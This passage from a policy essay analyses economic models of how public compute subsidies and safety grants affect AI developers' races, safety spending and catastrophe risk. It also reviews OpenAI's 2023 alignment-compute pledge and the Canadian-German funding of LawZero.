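One unit of data adds one unit of quality. If a firm uses V units, fine-tuning costs the developer c<sub>F</sub>V² in compute, and preparing the data costs the firm c<sub>V</sub>V². Because of the squares, each additional unit costs more than the one before. The number of customers who choose firm 1 is

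d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ<sub>p</sub>(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ<sub>q</sub>(q₁ − q₂)

where p is a product's price and q its quality. The two θs measure how readily customers switch to the firm with the lower price or the better product.

In Qian and colleagues' model, the government pays a share of the developer's compute costs. The developer then charges less for fine-tuning, so firms use more data and their products improve. Consumers always gain, but the paper calls the subsidy cost-effective only if they gain more than the government spends. It proves that this can happen only when c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> is below a certain threshold, which means compute and data preparation must both be fairly cheap. Two passages in the paper's policy discussion reverse this condition, but the proof and the abstract agree with each other.

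An example shows how the result arises. Let both θs equal 1, the quality of the original model 9 and the data cost c<sub>V</sub> 0.56, and suppose the government pays half of the compute cost. Solving the model's equations gives these changes, in the model's own units of money:

| | Cheap compute (c<sub>F</sub> = 0.2) | Expensive compute (c<sub>F</sub> = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Government spends | 5.8 | 9.3 |
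| Consumers gain | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Developer gains | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| The two firms together | gain 1.1 | lose 0.7 |

When compute is expensive, each improvement in quality costs the government more and benefits fewer customers. The two firms lose money because they compete harder on quality. They spend more on preparing data, and the developer charges them more for each use of its AI model. The developer gains in both cases, as it always does in this economic model.

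In the expensive case, everyone's gains and losses add up to 9.8, slightly more than the government spends. A government that counted the developer's profit as a benefit might therefore approve a subsidy that Qian and colleagues would reject. Their test makes more sense if the developer is foreign or taxpayers object to increasing its profits.

Qian and colleagues also find that too high a subsidy rate can waste money even when compute is cheap. In the example, consumers' gain exceeds the cost by 0.5 at a rate of 25%, by 0.7 at 50% and by 0.6 at 75%. They note that Beijing pays up to 30% of compute costs and Shenzhen up to 50%, but the model cannot show which city has chosen the better rate. Its costs are not in units that a government could measure, so officials cannot tell which side of the threshold they are on.

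The model also leaves out much of the industry. It has only one developer, so no competitor forces that developer to pass on its savings. In the model, inference (answering customers' questions) uses no compute, although it is a large expense for real developers.

For a government worried about the sellers of compute, the model's most important omission is the chip company. In the model, compute costs the same however much the developer buys. Suppose instead that a chip company raises its price and keeps half of the subsidy. In the cheap case, the compute cost c<sub>F</sub> rises from 0.20 to about 0.27. The government pays half of that, so the developer pays 0.13 instead of 0.10. Consumers now gain only 4.1 while the government spends 7.0, so the subsidy no longer repays its cost.

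Qian and colleagues expect compute subsidies to become more worthwhile as better chips make compute cheaper. They may be right over a decade, but chip rents rose for most of 2026. A large subsidy introduced during a shortage could push them even higher.

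## Does cheaper compute make competing developers safer?

A subsidy that reaches developers in full can still do harm if they spend the extra compute trying to beat one another. Developers can use compute to make their models more capable or to make them less likely to cause a disaster, and competition favours capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses an economic model of this choice to examine when cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely, and which developer a government should help if it helps only one.

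### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses X<sub>p</sub> for performance and X<sub>s</sub> for safety, it produces

p = B X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

s = A X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>

Here p is the performance of the developer's system. B measures how productive the developer is, and β measures how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance. A and α measure the same things for safety.

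The level of safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. If s is 10, a safe outcome is ten times as likely as a disaster, so its probability is 10/11, or about 91%.

The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect those odds. A high θ means a high safety tax, because a developer has to give up a lot of performance to be safe.

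The developers compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q<sub>1</sub> = p<sub>1</sub> / (p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>)

The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer d. If σ is the probability that no disaster happens, a developer expects to gain

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X<sub>s</sub> + X<sub>p</sub>)

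Suppose two identical developers each have odds of 10 to 1 of not causing a disaster. Each spends 6.6% of the prize on compute and would lose the equivalent of half the prize in a disaster. If either can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is (10/11)², or about 83%. Each developer then expects to gain 0.826 × 0.5 − 0.174 × 0.5 − 0.066, or 26% of the prize.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster, and the winner collects the prize if its own system is safe. The chance of a disaster is then the average of the developers' individual risks, weighted by their chances of winning, which comes to 9% in this example. The first version suits accidents that can happen at any laboratory, and the second suits a danger that arises only from the most advanced system.

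In both versions the developers choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither developer would do better by changing only its own.

### When a lower price makes developers less safe

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. The extra safety work multiplies its odds of safety by 2<sup>α</sup>, but the extra performance divides them by 2<sup>θβ</sup>, so the odds fall if θβ is greater than α.

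With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. When a developer with odds of 10 doubles all its compute, its odds fall to about 7.1 if θ is 2 and rise to about 11.9 if θ is 0.5.

However, developers can expand the two uses by different amounts. At θ = 2, a developer that doubled its performance compute could keep its odds at 10 by using four times as much compute for safety. The table compares doubling both uses with what two developers would choose if the price halved. Their choices come from solving the model's equations, again assuming that a disaster costs each developer half the prize.

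| | Odds for each developer | Chance that one developer causes a disaster | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| θ = 2, all compute doubles | 7.1 | 12.4% | 23.2% |
| θ = 2, price halves | 9.2 | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| θ = 0.5, all compute doubles | 11.9 | 7.8% | 14.9% |
| θ = 0.5, price halves | 11.3 | 8.2% | 15.6% |

When θ is 2 and the price of compute halves, the developers more than double their safety compute and increase their performance compute by 58%. The extra safety compute prevents most but not all of the damage.

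A government would therefore need to know θ to tell whether a general compute subsidy was safe, but Jensen and colleagues do not estimate it. They mention a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that safety may keep up with capability. But a chatbot's harmless answers are weak evidence about the safety of a much more capable system that could act on its own.

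### A very large subsidy for one developer

A government could also lower the price of compute for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount can make the risk of a disaster as low as the government wants. The subsidised developer becomes almost certain to win, so it gains little from more performance and spends its cheap compute on safety. A competitor paying full price has so little chance of winning that it also has less reason to risk a disaster.

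A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect. The next table continues the example with θ = 2, where either developer can cause a disaster. The last column assumes that the subsidised developer would otherwise spend $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's late-2026 rate.

| Price the subsidised developer pays | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Public cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
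| Full price | 50% | 17.4% | – |
| Half | 55% | 17.8% | $37bn |
| A tenth | 65% | 17.6% | $280bn |
| A hundredth | 75% | 15.3% | $2.4tn |
| A thousandth | 83% | 12.2% | $19tn |

Halving the price of compute makes both developers slightly less safe, and even a 90% discount leaves the risk a little higher than no subsidy. At a hundredth of the price, the subsidised developer devotes 95% of its compute to safety, compared with 57% at full price, but it also uses about 60 times as much compute. That amount equals almost six years of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the late-2026 rate, so no government could buy it for one developer in a year at anything near today's price.

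Different values of θ and d would change these figures. They are still a reason not to read the result as practical advice, because a subsidy can be huge by the standards of public budgets and far too small to help in the model. The half-price subsidy, for example, makes matters worse in the model even though it would cost about seven times the federal commitments to the Genesis Mission.

Developers' budgets are also growing so fast that a fixed subsidy soon covers a much smaller share of them. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2025, $10 billion a year would have covered its whole compute bill, but less than half of it a year later, according to figures in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan. Gan notes that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers, so the share would shrink more slowly elsewhere.

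The result also depends on a fixed prize. A real developer earns more from a better model even without a competitor, so a subsidised leader might keep putting compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would not strictly hold in that case.

None of this is a strong objection to the small awards that Canada and India make. A company that uses AI to read medical scans is not competing to build the most advanced system, so a refund on its cloud bill will not lead OpenAI to develop its models faster.

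### Helping the more productive developer

In the model, a government that can afford only a modest subsidy often does better by giving it to the developer that already gets more performance from its compute. Jensen and colleagues tested this with one developer twice as productive as the other and a subsidy that halved the price of compute.

When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Helping the leader widens its lead and relieves some of the pressure on it, while helping the other developer narrows that lead and makes both compete harder. At moderately high values of θ, helping only the leader was the best policy tested. At still higher values, giving no subsidy was better than helping only the leader, which was still better than helping the other developer or both.

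When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is instead the better choice, because both are willing to spend on safety and a wider gap mainly pushes the weaker one to spend less on it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

This conflicts with the credit-constraint argument for subsidies, which favours small developers. If a subsidy helps a small developer catch up with the leader, the race may become more dangerous. This risk arises only when the recipient has a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

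### Helping the more careful developer

Jensen and colleagues found that whether a government should prefer a safety-focused developer to a reckless one depends on how much the two differ and on why the safety-focused one is careful.

In the main comparison, the careful developer knows how hard safety is to achieve, while its rival thinks safety is easier than it is and so spends too little on it. If the rival's error is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is always better than helping the rival.

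The table gives the chance of a disaster in two such cases, with θ = 2 and a disaster that costs each developer half the prize. Two developers that knew the truth would each have odds of 10.

| Who gets compute at half price | Rival thinks its odds are 1.5 times as high as they are | Rival thinks they are 20 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| The careful developer | 10.6% | 20.4% |
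| Its rival | 10.9% | 23.5% |

When the rival is only slightly overconfident, subsidising the careful developer's compute reduces overall safety. With cheaper compute, the careful developer raises performance faster than safety, so its odds of a safe outcome fall from 9.7 to 9.3. The rival cuts safety to keep up, and its odds fall from 8.1 to 7.6. The careful developer now wins 54% of the time instead of 48%, but this offsets little of the loss because it is not much safer than its rival.

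The badly overconfident rival has odds of only about 2.5, so who wins matters much more, but the subsidy still reduces the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. The last column is clearer evidence that the government should not help the rival.

If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the careful one may not be the better choice, even when their beliefs differ very widely. The reckless developer can do damage without winning, and it may take more risks when it falls behind.

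A developer may also be careful because it has more to lose from a disaster (a higher d in the model). Jensen and colleagues found that in many such cases it is better to help the developer that has less to lose.

Suppose a disaster would be a loss worth half the prize to the careful developer and a quarter to its rival, either developer can cause one, and θ is again 2. Without a subsidy, the chance of a disaster is 19.1%. Halving the price of compute for the careful developer raises it to 19.8%, while halving it for the rival raises it to 19.5%. Subsidising the rival adds less risk because the careful developer sacrifices less safety when it falls behind. The difference is small, and it can reverse when θ is high, for example if safety work is very productive to begin with.

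Every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only because of the harm a disaster would cause. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. A government would have to tell the two kinds apart, and both have reason to call themselves safety-focused when they apply for money.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The argument against modest help assumes that the unsubsidised developer will cut safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looked for this behaviour in an online game. It analysed the choices of 338 people, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half steps for higher immediate pay. The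 player who was ahead at the end won a prize. But each unsafe choice increased the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, which was the most consistent pattern in the data.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had planned to test whether players responded to the level of risk and to their own taste for risk, and neither prediction held up. They looked at race position only afterwards. When both players had chosen the safe option in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis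 it was not significant.

Moreover, an accident in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in Jensen and colleagues' model hurts everyone. The experiment makes the catching-up mechanism more believable, but it cannot show how strongly an AI company would respond to a competitor's subsidy.

### What one round of choices leaves out

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for every combination they tested. This does not prove the claims mathematically, because an exception could lie between the tested combinations, although they chose these to cover the more likely values.

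The model's only input is compute, so it leaves out any shortage of safety researchers. It also has only one round, so a developer cannot react to a rival's progress or save money for later.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that decide over time how fast to advance while society's ability to keep AI safe improves at a steady rate. In the model, a disaster becomes possible once the leading system is more advanced than society can handle. When the firms are level, both pause if they are slightly past that limit but race if they are far past it. A subsidy that moved both firms forward quickly might therefore push them beyond the range in which they would have paused.

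Finally, the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model cannot enter or leave the race, although a real subsidy can change who competes.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary for general readers, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks it would probably be much better to make discounts conditional on what the developer does, such as passing a safety audit.

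### Rewarding safe behaviour instead

In another model, help depends on how developers behave. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies developers that can either work safely or ignore safety and move faster. An unsafe developer that wins or ties the race may lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy does well.

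Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe developers reach the prize sooner than two safe ones, so each earns 1.5 times as much per round unless there is a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is above 33%, both would do better by being safe. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour tends to spread unless the chance of a disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, competition leads developers to take risks that leave them all worse off.

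Han and colleagues then let safe developers reward one another with extra speed. If each gives up half its normal speed to increase another's by the full normal speed, two safe developers who reward each other both move at 1.5 times normal speed, as fast as unsafe developers. The rewarding strategy can then compete with unsafe developers when the chance of a disaster is above 67%, instead of 78%.

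Jensen and colleagues describe these rewards and penalties as government subsidies and taxes, but in the model the developers apply them to one another and bear the cost. A safe developer does best by accepting rewards and giving none, so few keep giving them. A government that paid for the rewards would remove that problem, but it would still have to identify the safe developers, because a general cut in the price of compute would speed up the unsafe ones too.

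Penalties slow unsafe developers down. In most of the range between 33% and 78%, they reduce unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards do. But when the risk is low, fast development may be better for everyone, and strong penalties can prevent it. Rewards do not have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

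### How many developers are in the race

Subsidies often aim to increase competition. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more competition can be dangerous when firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety.

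In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms expect AGI to leave them worse off, but they race anyway because a competitor's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

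UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms can spend on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That would be hard to combine with a programme to help new developers challenge the leaders. The researchers also see a case for a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

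*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches a different conclusion about competition. It studies players who all face disaster if their activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last, so money for a careful developer might change little. The two models differ on whether adding a competitor is harmful, so it is risky to base a subsidy on either one.

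Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem by modelling the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

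| Who decides | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule that binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the three-laboratory case, each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least 0.083, where a total hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe. Of that 0.083, 0.075 comes from competition for the prize, 0.005 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.0025 from a preference for earlier profits. Under a common rule that delayed all three equally, the month would be worth accepting for a cut of just 0.0025, because each laboratory's chance of winning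 would stay the same.

On these figures, a subsidy that brought a fourth laboratory to the frontier would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81% if the newcomer behaved like the others. A more cautious newcomer would do less harm, but Gan's results suggest that one laboratory's caution has a limited effect. If one of the three cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

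In the model, faster research also offsets part of the benefit of more safety spending. If all three laboratories raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54%, but by less than if they had not sped up.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario. The 75% and the 18 months come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the model so that three competing laboratories would use half their compute for capability research. When he instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces it to 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

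Gan's model assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of price, so it can't be used to predict the effect of cheaper compute. It is more useful for judging a subsidy that changes which developers compete. A subsidy that helps a safety-focused developer stay at the frontier adds a competitor that might otherwise have dropped out, and this improves safety only if that developer's good influence outweighs the extra pressure it puts on the others.

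## Can public money be tied to safety work?

A government could pay for safety research instead of making compute cheaper in general. It could support a developer it judges to be safety-focused, but officials would have to assess the whole organisation and how it might behave once it has more money. It could pay any developer for the safety part of its work, but officials would need to know what safety work the company would have done without the grant. Or it could fund researchers who don't work for a developer, who have fewer ways to divert the money but often lack access to the most advanced models.

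### How a safety grant can pay for something else

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and plans to use 5 for safety research. The government gives it 3 more, on condition that it uses them only for safety. The developer moves 3 units of its planned safety work to the public chips and uses the 3 units of its own that this frees to train a larger model. It still does 5 units of safety research. As with chips reserved for training, the developer has met the condition, but the grant has in effect supported something else, in this case capability research.

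This can happen even if the developer isn't cynical. If it always devotes 5% of its compute to safety, it will use 5.15 of its 103 units that way, and the government will have supplied 3 units to get an extra 0.15 units for safety.

Economists who study grants to local governments often find that more of the money stays with its intended purpose than this reasoning implies, which they call the flypaper effect. But compute is easier to redirect than a town's school budget. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports that Anthropic's registration document describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A grant to hire safety researchers may be harder to divert, because a company cannot reassign a specialist as quickly as a chip. However, the company can still hire fewer safety researchers with its own money.

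The next table compares some conditions a government could attach to a subsidy, assuming that the developer wants to do 5 units of safety research and will do more only if the terms require it.

| What the government offers | Developer's own safety compute | Public units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | – | 5 |
| 3 units for safety only | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 units for safety only | 0 | 8 | 8 |
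| One unit for each of the developer's own | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 units, if the developer keeps using 5 of its own | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Matching adds no safety research in this example, because the developer can reach its target with half as many units of its own. It works better with a developer that would do more safety research if it were cheaper. If that developer kept using 5 units of its own, the total would rise to 10. The government could also match only the units above 5, so a developer would receive nothing unless it used more than 5 of its own.

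Requiring the developer to maintain its own effort, as in the last row, is more reliable, but the government has to set the baseline well. If it requires 9 units of the developer's own compute for safety, the developer would have to add 4 units to receive 3, and would probably decline. A fixed number of units also becomes outdated quickly. If the developer's compute doubles to 200 units, it would normally use 10 for safety. With a baseline of 5, it can cut its own safety compute to 7, take the 3 public units and still use only 10 in total. A baseline of 5% of its compute would rise to 10 units and bring the total to 13.

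If a baseline depends on past behaviour, a developer that expects the scheme can also lower its baseline in advance, as with the credits for spending above a base. It would do this by cutting safety research, so announcing a safety subsidy could make its models less safe for a year.

### What counts as safety research?

A baseline is of little use unless someone can measure all of a developer's safety compute, including the part it pays for itself. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan notes that this figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so an auditor would have no complete record of safety compute to inspect.

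A cloud company can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not why. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use it to stop models giving dangerous advice, but also to make them more helpful and so easier to sell. Similarly, research on finding security flaws in software can help an engineer repair a program or a criminal attack it.

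A developer that receives money for safety research has a reason to classify ambiguous projects as safety research. If it reports 6% of its research compute as safety, it could raise that figure to 10% by relabelling another 4%, without changing any of its research.

An auditor could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of projects with the help of outside researchers. The government could also pay only after the review, so a developer that exaggerated would risk losing money. Reviewers would still disagree about some projects, and developers may not want outsiders to see their most valuable research.

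Current commitments do not go this far. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model does what its developers intend) and to let independent auditors assess their controls. But, as Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without asking how much safety research it does.

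### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety work in July 2023. It pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to the promised 20%. The pledge included no schedule for the intervening years and no duty to report, so outsiders had no published record to check these accounts against.

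The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023, not 20% of what it had later. Suppose OpenAI's compute then tripled every year, as Brockman said its compute spending would in 2026. Even if OpenAI had set aside the full 20% at once, it would have been about 7% of the company's compute after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

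A government could avoid these weaknesses in a grant agreement by specifying a share of current compute for each quarter and withholding payment when the developer falls short. Making that threat effective would be harder. OpenAI apparently put another use of its chips ahead of safety work, and a grant would have to be worth more to the company than that use.

### Who should give up the compute?

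A developer that does more safety research with its existing chips has to do less of something else. Gan asks whether the compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. His model covers a single developer until AI surpasses the best human experts, the same period as his model of competing laboratories.

The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from watching how customers use the models. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

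Taking the compute from customers reduces their current service, while taking it from capability research delays better models. That delay leaves more time to learn about safety before each advance, but the developer also spends longer at each level of capability, when something could go wrong. Under Gan's assumptions, the extra learning matters more, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

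The choice then depends on what happens when the period ends and the developer no longer needs its capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, and every month of delay postpones that gain. If they cannot use it, delay costs them much less. The table sets the figures for compute taken from customers at 100:

| Source of the extra safety compute | Services customers lose | Reduction in danger | Reduction per unit of services lost |
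|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 168 | 125 | 74 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 94 | 125 | 133 |

The developer loses less by taking compute from customers than from capability research if customers could eventually use more than 63.5% of all its compute. Below that share, it should also take compute from capability research.

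Gan illustrates the effect with a scenario in which catastrophe has a 75% probability if the developer goes at full speed. A regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. This cuts customers' share of compute from 45% to about 35% and raises the safety share to almost 15%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 58%.

Doing more of the safety research early reduces the probability of catastrophe further, to 51%, for the same loss to customers. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by the time the developer is halfway to the final level of capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less from research done early because the early models are less useful. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% at full speed, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

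As in Gan's model of competing laboratories, these percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The answer about who should give up compute is also sensitive to the share that capability research uses. If that share is above 64%, rather than the assumed 50%, slowing the research becomes the better choice however much compute customers could use. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went on something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes that on the 2026 figures the developer should take the compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

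It is also uncertain how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of the compute used, which makes the last unit of compute worth half as much as the average unit. If the value of extra compute falls faster than this, customers soon lose much more with each further unit taken from them, and more of the compute should come from capability research instead. Estimates of how customers respond to the price of AI services suggest that it does fall faster, but they cover only short-run responses.

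Gan does not model a public subsidy. In his model, the developer's total compute grows at a fixed rate, there are no prices, and a regulator can enforce any division of the compute. A government could buy extra chips for safety research so that the developer need not take compute from customers or capability research, but when chips are scarce, those chips would come at the expense of another buyer. Unless the subsidy's conditions prevent it, the developer could also cut its own safety compute and use it for something else.

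Gan also tests what happens when safety research speeds up capability research. Without this effect, a regulator who fixes the division of compute in advance loses little. In every case he tries with the 11.5% limit, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known how productive safety research would be. When safety research does speed up capability research, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Customers then give up less for safety research, because it also improves models, and a regulator who had known this could have required more of it. Finding out which projects also advance capability may therefore be more useful than finding out how productive safety research is.

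### Why a company may spend too little on safety

A developer has some commercial reason to make its models safe, but it may not receive the full benefit of doing so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine.

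A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge more for it. But the provider has to bargain over the fee after it has paid for the safety work. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider bears the whole cost of that work and gets only half of the gain. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more safety work, but each negotiates separately.

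The agencies can also train the model further on their own data. In Tsoy's model, the cost of each unit an agency sells, including the cost of accidents, is

c = a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The number ρ is below 1 because general data help less than data from the agency's own business. The number b measures how much accidents cost, and β how quickly they become rarer with more data.

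The next table gives an example with ρ at 0.5, β at 1, equal bargaining power and flat subscriptions. Without any policy, the provider contributes 30 units of safety and each agency adds 70.

| Policy | Provider's contribution | Each agency's contribution | Safety of the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Subsidy for half of the provider's safety costs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
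| Subsidy for three-quarters of the provider's safety costs | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Subsidy for half of the agencies' safety costs | 15 | 126 | 141 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | 30 | 111 | 141 |
| Audits that require a level of 141 | 30 | 111 | 141 |

The half-price subsidy raises the provider's safety work to the level that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and the agencies. But the finished products are no safer, because the agencies cut their own safety work by the same amount. This is fungibility between companies rather than within one. Subsidising the provider makes the products safer only if the subsidy is large enough that the agencies stop doing safety work altogether.

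Subsidising the agencies works better in this example because they more than make up for the provider's cutbacks. Fines and audits can achieve the same level of safety without subsidies, but they reduce profits and may discourage firms from using AI. If the rules are too strict, the provider may leave the market. Tsoy notes that subsidies increase both profits and safety, and that a government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

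The comparison favours audits too much, because Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The conditions on a subsidy would also be hard to enforce, since a company can describe ordinary product development as safety training. Competition also complicates the case for subsidising the agencies, which often do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profits because each hopes to win customers from the others.

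Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers frequent, smaller errors, such as abusive language or bad advice, that become rarer as a company trains on more data. Customers notice these errors and will pay to avoid them. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so customer fees would do little to reward the developer for preventing one. This suggests that public money for safety is less likely to displace private money if it pays for work with no obvious commercial value.

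### Supporting a developer built for safety

Canada and Germany have chosen to support a whole organisation. In September 2026 they promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

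LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to answer questions from evidence without pursuing goals of its own. It could monitor other AI systems and block dangerous actions. LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, in partnership with the companies Hypertec and 5C.

LawZero has much less room to divert a grant than a commercial developer does. It has no chatbot business to move its chips to, and it could not have paid for work on this scale itself. It began with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, so the public money is about seven times that amount. The most likely form of displacement is that donors who might have supported LawZero now give to someone else.

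The government still has to judge whether the work will make AI safer. LawZero describes its goal as AI that is both safe and capable, and expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discoveries. If it does, other developers may copy its methods to make their own models more capable, whether or not they copy its safeguards. Scientist AI could also work as intended but have little effect if leading developers do not adopt it.

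LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It will now depend on the Canadian and German governments for most of its money. Both governments see the project partly as a way to strengthen technological sovereignty, and that aim could conflict with safety if ministers later want a national competitor to American models. Committing the money for several years and having independent scientists review the work would give LawZero some protection.

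The sum is large for safety research but small compared with spending on AI development. It would cover about two days of Anthropic's compute at the late-2026 rate, and Canada has agreed to invest up to ten times its LawZero contribution in Cohere. At this size, LawZero is unlikely to intensify the race to build the most capable model. The results on helping one competitor at the expense of another would matter more if governments tried to make LawZero a frontier developer.

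### Paying researchers outside the companies

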